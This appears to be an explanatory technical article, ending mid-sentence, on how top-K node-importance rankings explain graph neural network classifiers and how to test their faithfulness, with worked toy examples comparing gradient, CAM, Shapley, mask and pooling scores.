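# Top-K node rankings as explanations of graph classifiers, and how to test their faithfulness

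## What does it mean to call the top-K nodes the explanation?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input, meaning a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. In a brain scan, the nodes are regions, and an edge joins two regions whose activity rises and falls together. A graph classifier is a graph neural network that assigns one label to the whole graph, such as "mutagenic" to a molecule or "schizophrenia" to a scan. Because the label comes without reasons, a common way to explain it is to score every node for its importance to the prediction and present the K highest-scoring nodes, called the top-K set, as the explanation. Readers interpret this set in several different ways, and evidence for one interpretation can be poor evidence for the others.

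### From a molecule to a label

Nitrobenzene is a small enough example to work through by hand. Without its hydrogens, which chemists usually omit from drawings, it has nine atoms: a ring of six carbons, a nitrogen attached to one of them, and two oxygens attached to the nitrogen. Its graph has nine nodes, one for each atom, and nine edges, one for each bond. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it. Here they are (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for nitrogen and (0, 0, 1) for oxygen.

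Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models for graph data fit a single scheme with two phases. In the first phase, message passing, the model keeps a state for every node, which at the start holds just the node's features, and updates all the states together over several rounds. One round looks like this:

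$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the current state of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ holds the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. The model learns the functions $M$ and $U$ during training.

In the simplest case, the message is the neighbour's state, and the update adds all incoming messages to the node's own state. (The graph isomorphism network, which Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe for brain graphs in *BrainIB++*, does nearly this and then passes the total through a learned function.) After one round, the nitrogen in nitrobenzene has the state (1, 1, 2), which counts one carbon, the nitrogen itself and two oxygens. The carbon next to it has (3, 1, 0), which includes no oxygen. After a second round, that carbon has (10, 2, 2), which includes contributions from the oxygens two bonds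 away. In general, k rounds gather information from everything within k edges of a node, as the software toolkit *DGL-LifeSci* (2021) describes it. A high score on that carbon's final state may therefore depend a good deal on the oxygens.

The second phase is the readout, which pools the node states into one vector for the whole graph. Summing the nine states after the first round gives (19, 4, 4). Gilmer and colleagues require the readout to give the same result for any ordering of the nodes, since the numbering of atoms is arbitrary. Sums and averages both do. A final small network turns the pooled vector into a score for each label, such as a probability of 0.9 for "mutagenic".

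### Score, sort, keep K

By this point the contributions of all nine atoms are combined in one vector, and the output doesn't show which atoms mattered. An explainer is a procedure that assigns each node (or edge) an importance score, using methods that range from gradients to trial deletions. The K highest-scoring nodes form the top-K set, and everything else in the graph is its complement.

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on molecules that they had labelled by their own rules. One rule was that a molecule "binds" if it contains a phenyl group, a ring of six carbons. For one such molecule, the atom scores in descending order begin 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09, 0.07, 0.03, 0.02. The first six atoms are the ring, so the explanation is exactly right with K = 6. Someone who stopped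 at the largest drop in the scores would choose K = 3 and get only half the ring.

So the choice of K matters, and the scores do not determine it. Researchers fix K mainly to keep the explanation small enough for people to understand. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark on failures in electrical grids, applied the top-K rule to edges instead of nodes. Of the three ways it considered to shrink an explanation, only this one limits the size regardless of the graph and explainer. The benchmark set K from the known answers, using the largest number of failed lines in any grid of the dataset, but that number is not available for a new problem.

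Researchers usually present the result as a picture or a list. *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* describes the standard display in drug discovery, which colours each atom of the molecular drawing by its importance. Toxicologists use such highlights to look for the fragment behind a toxic prediction. Hu and colleagues call ranking the top K nodes a popular method of explanation in brain imaging, where the display is often a table of regions or a brain map with those regions marked. Power engineers look for the lines that matter in a predicted blackout.

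### Relied on, expected, or causal

Highlighting a nitro group (the nitrogen and two oxygens of nitrobenzene) can mean at least three things. The first is that the classifier relies on these atoms for its output. This is faithfulness, and it is a claim about a particular model. Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, note that importance reflects what one network has learned, so different nodes may be important to another network trained for the same task. The second is that a chemist would have pointed to the same atoms. This is plausibility, which *BAGEL* (2022), an early benchmark, measures by closeness to human rationales. The third is that these atoms make the molecule mutagenic, which is a claim about chemistry whose truth doesn't depend on any model.

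Suppose a classifier correctly labels a molecule as mutagenic. The molecule has a nitro group on an aromatic ring, three chlorine atoms and a short side chain. The side chain damages DNA through a reaction nobody has yet described, and the nitro group happens to be inert in this compound. The classifier relies on the chlorines because most chlorinated molecules in its training data were mutagenic. With K = 3, the chlorines are then a faithful explanation, though no chemist would expect them and they have nothing to do with the cause. The nitro group is a plausible explanation, but it is neither faithful nor the cause. Three atoms of the side chain would be the true cause, though neither the classifier nor the chemist relies on them.

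The molecule is invented, but the same mismatches occur in real compounds. Nitro groups on aromatic rings are a textbook warning sign for mutagenicity because bacterial enzymes reduce them to a reactive compound. Yet *Bacterial mutagenicity test data* (Hakura, Awogi and colleagues, 2021) notes that nitrobenzene itself is not mutagenic. Of the nine nitrobenzenes in its collection of Ames tests, the standard bacterial assay, five were negative. So were three of five aromatic amines, another classic alert. These numbers are small and the compounds come from drug manufacturing, so the rates will not carry over to chemicals at large, but they show that a compound can contain an alert without being mutagenic. Expert knowledge also misses some causes of mutagenicity. Derek Nexus, a program built on such knowledge, missed eight of the 23 mutagens on which Hakura and colleagues scored it.

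In the widely used Mutagenicity dataset of 4,337 molecules, the "ground-truth" explanations are the nitro and amino groups (*NICE*, 2026). When researchers grade an explainer against this ground truth, it scores well for highlighting those groups, regardless of what the classifier computed.

The best evidence for reliance without causation again comes from McCloskey and colleagues, because they wrote the rules themselves and knew the right answer for every molecule. One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group together. A graph convolution network separated positives from negatives almost perfectly on held-out molecules, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.995, where 1.0 is perfect. But the atom scores separated the atoms in the rule from the rest with an AUC of only 0.7. Either the explainer was at fault or the model had learned something else. To find out, they took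 a molecule with misplaced scores on some ring atoms, altered those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, yet the model's probability dropped from 0.97 to 0.20. This shows that the model had not learned the rule, but it doesn't prove that every highlight was accurate, because the edit changed more than the highlighted atoms. They found at least one such edit for every rule on which the atom scores had done poorly.

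*PowerGraph* provides the opposite case, in which the model does not rely on the true cause. A physical simulation records which lines fail in each cascade, so the true cause is known, and the best classifiers reached balanced accuracies above 0.97. In two of the four grid systems, removing the failed lines barely changed the classifier's output. The gradient-based explainers, which did best on faithfulness overall, included none of the failed lines in their explanations. The benchmark had only 154 and 11 grids to explain for those two systems, so they provide limited evidence, and one method, GSAT, was both accurate and faithful.

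In practice, the readings get confused with one another. *Drug screening for α-synuclein aggregation inhibitors via multimodal graph neural network* scored the atoms of 961 compounds, matched the high-scoring atoms in a sample of 200 to pharmacologically significant groups, and took the result as confirmation that the model agrees with medicinal chemistry. The match shows that the scores are plausible, but it is a finding about the model only if the scores are also faithful, which agreement with chemists cannot establish. *SMILESGNN* (2026) is more careful. Its highlights on six confidently predicted toxic molecules also match known patterns, but it presents them as qualitative evidence about the model, not as proof of causality.

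Disagreement with experts is just as hard to interpret. In *What Molecular Structure Cannot Tell Us* (2026), the explainer for a toxicity model highlights the aromatic ring of aspirin, although the pharmacologically relevant part is the carboxyl group. The paper attributes the error to the model's message-passing layers, which is reasonable, but a bad explainer would highlight the same ring. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) argues that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour even where that departs from human labels. This is surely right for anyone auditing a model, but a chemist looking for new mechanisms has a different aim. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) distinguishes "phenomenon-focused" explanations, which seek patterns behind the true label, from "model-focused" ones, which account for what the model does.

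### Sufficient and necessary

Faithfulness has to be tested against the model alone, and nearly all such tests change part of the graph and check how the output responds. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, sort these tests by which part changes. A set of nodes is sufficient if the output stays the same when only the rest of the graph is changed, and necessary if the output changes when only the set is changed. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) holds that a good explanation should be both.

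Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy. The entire graph is always a sufficient explanation, because there is nothing outside it whose change could affect the output. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, make this point for models that label single nodes, and require a minimal set, from which no item can be removed without losing the guarantee that the prediction stays the same. Their procedure starts with everything and drops one item at a time, restoring an item only if the prediction could change without it.

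Even a minimal sufficient set may fail on necessity. Suppose a classifier answers "mutagenic" whenever it finds a nitro group, and a molecule has two of them. Either group alone is sufficient for that answer, but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves the point with a simpler classifier that checks only whether a graph has any edge. On a triangle, a single edge is a perfectly sufficient explanation but gets a necessity score of zero. The score rises above zero only when the explanation includes all three edges. A reader shown only one edge, or one nitro group, would wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on it.

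Rules that join conditions with "and" cause the reverse failure, where a node is necessary but not sufficient. If a classifier had actually learned the amine, ether and phenyl rule, removing the nitrogen of a molecule's only amine would flip the prediction, but keeping only that nitrogen would not restore it.

*PowerGraph* notes that explanations that are too small are not sufficient and ones that are too large are not necessary. The claim about large explanations depends on how necessity is tested. If the test deletes the whole set at once, even the full graph will usually pass as necessary, because a model seldom gives an empty graph the same label as the original graph. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues instead grade necessity by sampling many changes to the set and counting how often the label flips. When each change alters only a few nodes, adding irrelevant nodes to the set lowers the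 count.

Fixing K in advance keeps a set from growing to the whole graph, but it can also rule out a correct answer. The amine, ether and phenyl rule involves at least eight atoms: one nitrogen, one oxygen and six carbons. If a model follows this rule, no top-5 set can be sufficient, however good the node scores are.

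## What do the node scores measure?

Explainers that rank nodes give each node a score, but the scores measure different things. Some measure how quickly the output would change if the node's features changed slightly. Others measure how far the output falls when the node is removed, and still others measure how much the node's final state adds to the label's score. So two explainers can both be correct about the same model and still rank different nodes highest.

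Even a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, can produce such a disagreement. Each node has a single feature, which is 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The model uses the update from the nitrobenzene example, in which every node adds its neighbours' states to its own. After one round the states are 2, 3 and 1, and after a second they are 5, 6 and 4. The readout sums them to a score of 15, and the model labels any graph with a positive score "active".

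### Gradients

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an input. *BayesGrad* (2018), an early paper on explaining graph predictions, gives the usual node score as

$$s_i = \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\|$$

where $f$ is the model's raw output, $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, and the bars take the length of the vector of slopes. In the chain, raising the feature of A or C by one raises the output by 5. Raising B's feature by one raises it by 7, because messages from the middle reach the readout by more routes. B therefore has the highest gradient score, even though its feature is zero and it adds nothing of its own to the 15.

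When nodes have several features, the length also includes slopes for properties the node doesn't have. For a carbon atom with features (1, 0, 0), it includes how the output would change if the atom became slightly nitrogen or oxygen.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, object that a gradient shows only sensitivity, which differs from importance. They add that gradients fail where a model is saturated, meaning its output barely responds to any change. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as the amount of nitro in a molecule grows to one full group, then stays at 1. In a molecule with two nitro groups, a slight change to either one doesn't affect the output, so both get a gradient score of zero.

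Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slope along a path. The path runs from a baseline $x'$, often all zeros, to the actual features $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

If a node has several features, its score is the sum of their scores. On the first half of the path, the two nitro groups still raise the output, so each gets a score of 0.5. In the chain, all slopes are constant, so each score is slope times feature, which gives 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. These add up to 15, the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients thus divides the output among the nodes whose features produced it, while the edges stay in place throughout. McCloskey and colleagues used this method for their atom scores.

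### Last-layer scores and the mixing of nodes

Class activation mapping (CAM), which comes from image recognition, starts from the other end of the network. It applies to classifiers that average the final node states and pass the average through one linear layer. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, describe the calculation, which applies the classifier's weights to each node's state before the averaging:

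$$s_v = w_c \cdot h_v^{(L)}$$

Here $h_v^{(L)}$ is the state of node $v$ after the last of $L$ rounds, and $w_c$ holds the weights for label $c$. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other readouts by using average gradients as the weights. With $z_c$ as the raw score for the label, $n$ as the number of nodes and $k$ as the index of an entry in the state vector, the formulas are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_{v,k}}, \qquad s_v = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k h_{v,k}\Big)$$

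ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The readout in the chain is a plain sum, so each node's CAM score is its final state. The scores are 5, 6 and 4, which break the total of 15 exactly into final states. But each final state mixes contributions from different nodes, and because this model is linear, we can trace each contribution back to the node that supplied it.

| Final state of | Supplied by A | Supplied by B | Supplied by C | CAM score |
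|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The rows add up to the CAM scores and the columns to the Integrated Gradients scores. B ranks first under CAM with 6 points, all from its neighbours. A supplied 10 of the 15 points, but its CAM score is only 5, and one of those points came from C.

The same thing happens in any message-passing network, because a node's last-layer score reflects everything its state has gathered from up to $L$ edges away. CAM assumes that final node states reflect the importance of the inputs, which Yuan and colleagues call a heuristic that may not hold. Nishino and colleagues apply CAM to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Each node in their graph is a short stretch of one sensor's signal, with edges to neighbouring sensors and to the stretches just before and after.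 A highlighted stretch at one sensor may therefore get its score from the signal at a neighbouring sensor.

Message passing mixes information between nodes faster in dense graphs. In *Universum Inspired Graph Contrast Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Identification*, Qin, Hong and colleagues (2026) compute Grad-CAM scores for 90 brain regions at the last graph layer of a depression classifier. They describe the score as the sensitivity of the label to small changes in one region's representation while the others stay fixed. The edge weight between two regions is the absolute correlation of their signals, so nearly every pair has an edge, and after one round of message passing each region's representation contains information from nearly every other region. A high score for the left amygdala, one of the regions they report, could therefore partly reflect activity elsewhere.

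*Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) averages Grad-CAM scores over all layers to get smoother results. This gives some weight to earlier node states, which are less mixed with those of other nodes, but the averaged scores no longer divide the output among the nodes at any one layer.

The readout also affects how scores are distributed across nodes. Sums and averages pass gradients back to all nodes, whereas a maximum passes them back only to the node with the largest value. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the example of an infection that could have come from any of several sick neighbours. With a maximum, the explanation includes only one of those neighbours.

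### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The most direct way to score a node is to remove it and run the model again:

$$s_i = f(G) - f(G \setminus i)$$

The chain's output falls from 15 to 4 without A, to 3 without B and to 8 without C, so the leave-one-out scores are 11, 12 and 7. B comes first again, this time because removing it cuts the only connection between A and C. The scores add up to 30, twice the output, because removing a node also removes what other nodes would have contributed through it.

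These scores depend on what "remove" means. If B stays in place and only its feature is set to zero, nothing changes, because the feature was already zero. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) reports that leave-one-out scores, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are all equal in a network with one linear layer that labels a single node. The chain's model is also linear in its features, but B passes messages between its neighbours, which is enough to make the scores differ.

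Leave-one-out considers only one situation, in which every other node is present. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, considers all of them. Build the graph by adding nodes one at a time, record how much the output rises when node $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order. In Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, the equivalent formula runs over all sets $S$ of other nodes:

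$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the nodes in $S$ are present. The three nodes of the chain can arrive in six orders. A adds 2 in three of them, when B is not yet there to pass its signal on. It adds 8 when only B is present, and 11 in the two orders where it arrives last, for an average of 6. The averages for B and C are 5.5 and 3.5.

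| Score | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 7 | 5 | B |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 0 | 5 | A |
| CAM | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| Leave-one-out (node deleted) | 11 | 12 | 7 | B |
| Shapley (nodes deleted) | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | A |

Every number in the table is correct, so computing the scores more accurately would not remove the disagreement. With K = 2, Integrated Gradients selects A and C, which is right for someone who wants to know where the signal came from. Leave-one-out selects A and B, the right choice for finding the nodes whose removal, one at a time, would lower the score most. All five methods also reduce any joint effects of the nodes to one number per node.

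Jena and colleagues list the properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The scores add up to the full output, interchangeable nodes score the same, a node that never changes anything scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. These properties hold for any choice of $v$, but $v$ depends on how one represents an absent node. QGShap replaces the features of absent nodes with zeros. Under that rule, the chain's Shapley values become 10, 0 and 5, the same as Integrated Gradients, and B, previously a close second, scores zero.

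Computing exact values also requires the model's output for every subset of nodes. Nitrobenzene has 512 subsets, but a brain graph with 90 regions has about 10²⁷. Most methods therefore sample subsets and accept some error. Jena and colleagues describe an exception, GraphSHAP-IQ, which computes exact values when the readout and output layer are linear. Each node's final state depends only on its neighbourhood, so linearity allows the problem to be split into smaller ones. The method becomes impractical when the neighbourhoods are large, and its values are not guaranteed to be exact if the readout is nonlinear.

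### Learned masks

GNNExplainer, one of the earliest and most influential explainers built for graph networks, searches for a small subgraph on which the model is as certain as possible. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, state the goal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much the subgraph $G_S$ reduces uncertainty about the predicted label $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S} \; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S) \quad \text{with} \quad |G_S| \le K_M$$

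$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant once training has ended, so only the second matters. Ying and colleagues set the size limit $K_M$ to 10 on their real datasets.

A graph has too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. In the common form that He and colleagues describe, it minimises

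$$-\log P(y \mid A \odot \Omega) + \alpha \sum \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega)$$

The first term is small when the classifier still gives the masked graph the original label $y$. Here $A$ is the matrix of edges, and $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its weight $\omega_{ij}$. The second term adds a penalty $\alpha$ for keeping edges, and the third pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

A high mask value means that an edge helps preserve the label enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it, which is closer to sufficiency than to necessity. The result therefore depends on the size of the penalty. With no penalty, the explainer keeps both edges of the chain. With a high enough penalty it drops both, because the three nodes without edges still have a score of 3, which is a probability of 0.95 if the model uses the standard sigmoid function.

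The masks also reveal little about how much an edge matters. He et al. proved that the best mask value for an edge is 1 if strengthening it always raises the label's score, however slightly, and 0 if strengthening it always lowers the score. The size penalty also pushes irrelevant edges to 0, so the mask doesn't distinguish them from edges that count against the label. In one experiment, they trained a one-layer linear model to tell whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.998) to those produced by a rule that gives 1 to edges with a clearly positive gradient and 0 to all others. Running the explainer again for the opposite label recovered the negative evidence.

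The proof does not carry over directly to graph classifiers. When He and colleagues varied the edge weights in such models between 0 and 1, almost every gradient changed sign, although the masks still resembled the simple rule. GNNExplainer also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same graph can produce different masks. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) instead treats each edge as selected independently with its own probability and uses that probability as the edge's score.

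### Attention weights

Some graph networks compute weights during prediction that could be used as importance scores. In a graph attention network, each node takes a weighted average of its incoming messages, with learned weights that sum to one. A large weight does not necessarily mean that the sending node is important to the prediction, because the weight describes only how one node combines its incoming messages in one round. A message with weight 0.9 contributes nothing if its content is zero, and the receiving node may itself have little effect on the output. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a label.

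An edge has a separate weight in every round, and Ying and colleagues averaged these weights because there was no obvious way to combine them. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) use a two-layer example to show the problem with averaging. An edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first round and 0.25 in the second. The target keeps only 0.25 of its own state in the second round, so the edge's first-round contribution is multiplied by 0.25. The edge's share is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, whereas the average is 0.575.

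To test the two calculations, Shin and colleagues weakened one edge at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, the averaged weights of a two-layer model had a correlation of only 0.18 with this drop. Multiplying the weights along each path raised the correlation to 0.85. For GATv2, a later attention design, it rose only from 0.01 to 0.10. These experiments used models that label single nodes, where every path ends at a known target. In a graph classifier, the paths end at every node, and the node representations then pass through the readout and final layers.

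### Models that discard nodes themselves

In a top-K pooling layer, the classifier itself selects nodes in the middle of its calculation. *Graph U-Nets* (2019) scores each node by how far its current state $x_i$ points along a learned direction $p$:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i \cdot p}{\|p\|}$$

The layer keeps the k nodes with the highest scores and drops the rest. In most such methods, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Graph Representation Learning* (2023), the remaining nodes keep the edges between them. The layer also multiplies their states by a gate based on their scores, which lets training adjust the scoring rule.

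The nodes that pooling keeps look like an ideal explanation because the later layers receive only those nodes. *The Combination of a Graph Neural Network Technique and Brain Imaging* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviews several diagnostic models whose developers use pooling scores to identify brain regions as biomarkers. *Interpreting the Mechanism of Synergism for Drug Combinations* (2022) goes further and interprets a gene's score as the probability that the gene causes two drugs to reinforce each other.

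But pooling usually comes after at least one round of message passing. Suppose the chain's model pools after the first round, when the states of A, B and C are 2, 3 and 1, and keeps only the node with the highest state. The rest of the computation then depends only on B's state of 3, all of which came from the discarded nodes, 2 from A and 1 from C. Deleting A and C after the selection would change nothing, but blanking their features at the start would leave B with a state of zero.

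This leakage is often deliberate. *Structure-Feature based Graph Self-adaptive Pooling* (2020) combines the features of neighbouring nodes before discarding any, precisely so that the surviving nodes carry information from the others. It makes for a better classifier and a worse explanation. In *Self-Attention Graph Pooling* (2019), the scores themselves come from a graph convolution, so a node's neighbours also help decide whether it survives. (Self-explainable graph neural networks, which select a subgraph and predict from it, can leak in similar ways.)

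A high pooling score means that the model kept the node. The layers that follow determine whether the node counts for or against a label, so even without leakage, the score would not be evidence for a particular label. In *Graph U-Nets*, the direction $p$ is the same for every input, so a brain region can score highly in both patients and healthy people because its state helps to tell them apart.

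### From edges to nodes, and from signed to unsigned

GNNExplainer and many other explainers score edges, so ranking nodes requires converting edge scores to node scores. The edge scores don't determine which conversion rule to use, and the choice can change the ranking. In the chain, cutting the edge A–B lowers the output by 9, and cutting B–C lowers it by 6. If each node receives the sum of its edges' scores, B ranks first with 15, ahead of A with 9 and C with 6. If it receives the average, A ranks first with 9 and B drops to 7.5. Sums favour nodes with many edges, while averages penalise a node for having a weak edge beside a strong one.

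Another option is to keep the highest-scoring edges and take the nodes they touch, as *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes. The number of nodes then varies, since three edges touch three nodes if they form a triangle but six if they share no nodes. The conversion also discards which edges mattered. If a model relies on two sides of a triangle and ignores the third, the node list contains all three corners, and the subgraph drawn between them includes the ignored side.

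Ranking signed scores by absolute value hides whether each node counts for or against the label. Suppose a classifier's score for "mutagenic" includes +4 from a nitro group, +3 from a chlorine and −5 from a carboxyl group, with nothing from the rest of the molecule. The carboxyl group comes first by absolute value, so a reader will take it for the main reason for the label when it is the main evidence against it. The gradient length in *BayesGrad* has the same problem, because a length has no sign. Grad-CAM's ReLU would instead set the carboxyl group to zero, level with the irrelevant atoms, and leave the nitro group and the chlorine at the top. Those two do support the label, but the ranking would no longer show that the decision was close, with 7 points for the label and 5 against.

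## Can a ranking of single nodes capture what the model uses?

Choosing the K highest-scoring nodes gives the right set if each node's contribution doesn't depend on which other nodes are present. When nodes work together or can replace one another, even correct scores can produce the wrong set.

### When contributions add up

Let $v(S)$ be the model's raw score when only the nodes in $S$ are present, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. In the simplest case, the score is a sum of separate contributions:

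$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Removing node $i$ always lowers this score by $w_i$, so its leave-one-out score and its Shapley value both equal $w_i$. Keeping the top-K nodes gives the highest score possible with K nodes, because swapping one of them for another node can never raise the score. This holds for every K, so one ranking is enough. Deleting the top-K nodes also lowers the score at least as much as deleting any other K nodes. A sigmoid at the end of the model doesn't change which sets are best to keep or delete, because a higher raw score still means a higher probability.

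"Best" here means the highest score for the label, which may not be the score closest to the original. In the earlier molecule with contributions of +4, +3 and −5, the two highest-scoring parts score 7 on their own, while the whole molecule scores 2.

Whether contributions add up depends on both the model and how the explainer removes nodes. In the chain A–B–C, they add up if the explainer sets features to zero, but not if it deletes nodes. With deletion, A alone scores 2 and B alone scores 0, but together they score 8 because they pass messages to each other.

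Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, measure such joint effects with Möbius interactions:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The interaction between two nodes is their score together minus their separate scores, so A and B have an interaction of 8 − 2 − 0 = 6. The full score of 15 consists of 2 from A, 1 from C, 6 from the interaction between A and B, 3 from the interaction between B and C, and 3 that appear only when all three are present. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its nodes. A therefore gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, as in the previous section, but we can't tell from that 6 how much came from A alone. The separate scores of the nodes in every group add up to the group's score if and only if all interactions are zero.

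### Five atoms and no correct ranking

Suppose that only five atoms of a molecule affect a classifier's score. Atoms a, b and c are the nitrogen and two oxygens of a nitro group, and d and e are chlorines on separate carbons. The nitro group adds 6 points, but only if it is complete, and each chlorine adds 2.5:

$$v(S) = 6\,[a, b, c \in S] + 2.5\,[d \in S] + 2.5\,[e \in S]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the whole molecule scores 11. Leave-one-out gives 6 to each atom of the nitro group, because removing any one of them breaks the group, and 2.5 to each chlorine. The Shapley value splits the 6 points equally among the three nitro atoms, so each gets 2, and again gives each chlorine 2.5. It therefore ranks the chlorines above the nitro atoms, the reverse of the leave-one-out order.

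| | Two atoms | Score if kept | Three atoms | Score if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the leave-one-out ranking | a, b | 0 | a, b, c | 6 |
| Top of the Shapley ranking | d, e | 5 | d, e, a | 5 |
| Best possible set | d, e | 5 | a, b, c | 6 |

(Where atoms tie, the table takes them in alphabetical order.)

The best pair and the best triple have no atom in common. The top three atoms in any ranking include the top two, so no ranking can give the best set at both K = 2 and K = 3, however good the scores are. Using the wrong set can change the predicted label. If the classifier predicts "mutagenic" above 5.5 points, keeping only the nitro group preserves that prediction, but keeping only the top three atoms by Shapley value does not.

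The best pair of atoms to delete is different again. Deleting a and d lowers the score by 8.5 points, because losing one atom is enough to break the nitro group. Neither ranking puts one atom from the nitro group and one from outside it in the top two. Leave-one-out ranks a and b first, but both are in the nitro group, so once a is gone, deleting b makes no further difference.

Trained networks can also depend on complete groups of nodes. Muschalik and colleagues examined a 30-atom molecule that a network had correctly labelled mutagenic, and found that the largest contributions came from interactions within the nitro groups, not from the nitrogen atoms themselves. In a 21-atom molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction was among all six ring carbons. We can't infer from these two examples how common such interactions are.

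### Substitutes and majorities

Nodes can also duplicate one another, like the two nitro groups in an earlier example. Suppose a model adds 10 points if node p or node q is present, and 1 point for node r. Removing either p or q alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both nodes zero and ranks r first. But removing p and q together would lower the score from 11 to 1 and could easily change the decision.

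The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 1, so p and q rank highest. Deleting that pair removes the most points, but keeping it preserves only 10 of the 11, because q adds nothing once p is present. Keeping p and r preserves all 11. The Möbius interaction of p and q is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10, and a negative value like this is a sign of redundancy.

Some decisions don't depend on any small set of nodes. For example, a classifier might label a brain scan "patient" if at least 46 of 90 regions are overactive. If a scan has 60 overactive regions, removing any one leaves the label unchanged, so every leave-one-out score for the label is zero. If removed regions count as inactive, it takes 15 deletions to change the label and at least 46 overactive regions to preserve it. Each overactive region has a Shapley value of 1/60, so there are about 75 billion equally good top-10 lists. In a trained network, small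 differences between regions would break the ties, and the resulting list would look like a specific finding.

The count is a sum of separate contributions, so if we keep any ten overactive regions, no other ten would be better, but ten are far too few to preserve the label.

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) suspect that two popular benchmarks also reward using information from the whole graph. One contains molecules from chemical assays, and the other sentences turned into graphs of words. On both, models designed to select a small subgraph gave nearly the same score to every edge. An ordinary graph network with no selection step reached 70% test accuracy on the molecules and 80% on the sentences, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two selecting models. In the sentence graphs, the node features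 come from a language model that mixes information between words, so even a single word's features can reflect the whole sentence. The nearly uniform edge scores are consistent with the selecting models using the whole graph, but they could also mean that these models failed to learn which edges mattered.

### When only the whole graph is strictly faithful

The same paper proves (Proposition 4) that when an injective graph network chooses between two labels, the only strictly faithful explanation of its output for a graph is the entire graph. Injective networks never give two different graphs the same output. Strict faithfulness requires sufficiency and necessity without exceptions, meaning that no change to the rest of the graph may affect the output and every change to the explanation must.

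If an explanation leaves out a single edge, deleting that edge produces a different graph, and an injective network must give that graph a different probability. The explanation is therefore not strictly sufficient, because a change outside it affected the output. The same argument rules out every explanation that omits any part of the graph. The entire graph is always sufficient, and every change to it changes the output. For models that label single nodes, the corresponding explanation is everything within $L$ edges of the target, where $L$ is the number of message-passing rounds.

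These explanations are the same whatever the network has learned, so they are useless for understanding a particular model. Yet researchers have good reason to want injective networks, because a network that gives two graphs the same output can't learn to tell them apart. Graph networks also need injective steps to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for distinguishing graphs. Azzolin and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between how many graphs a network can distinguish and how informative its strictly faithful explanations can be.

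The theorem relies on several assumptions:

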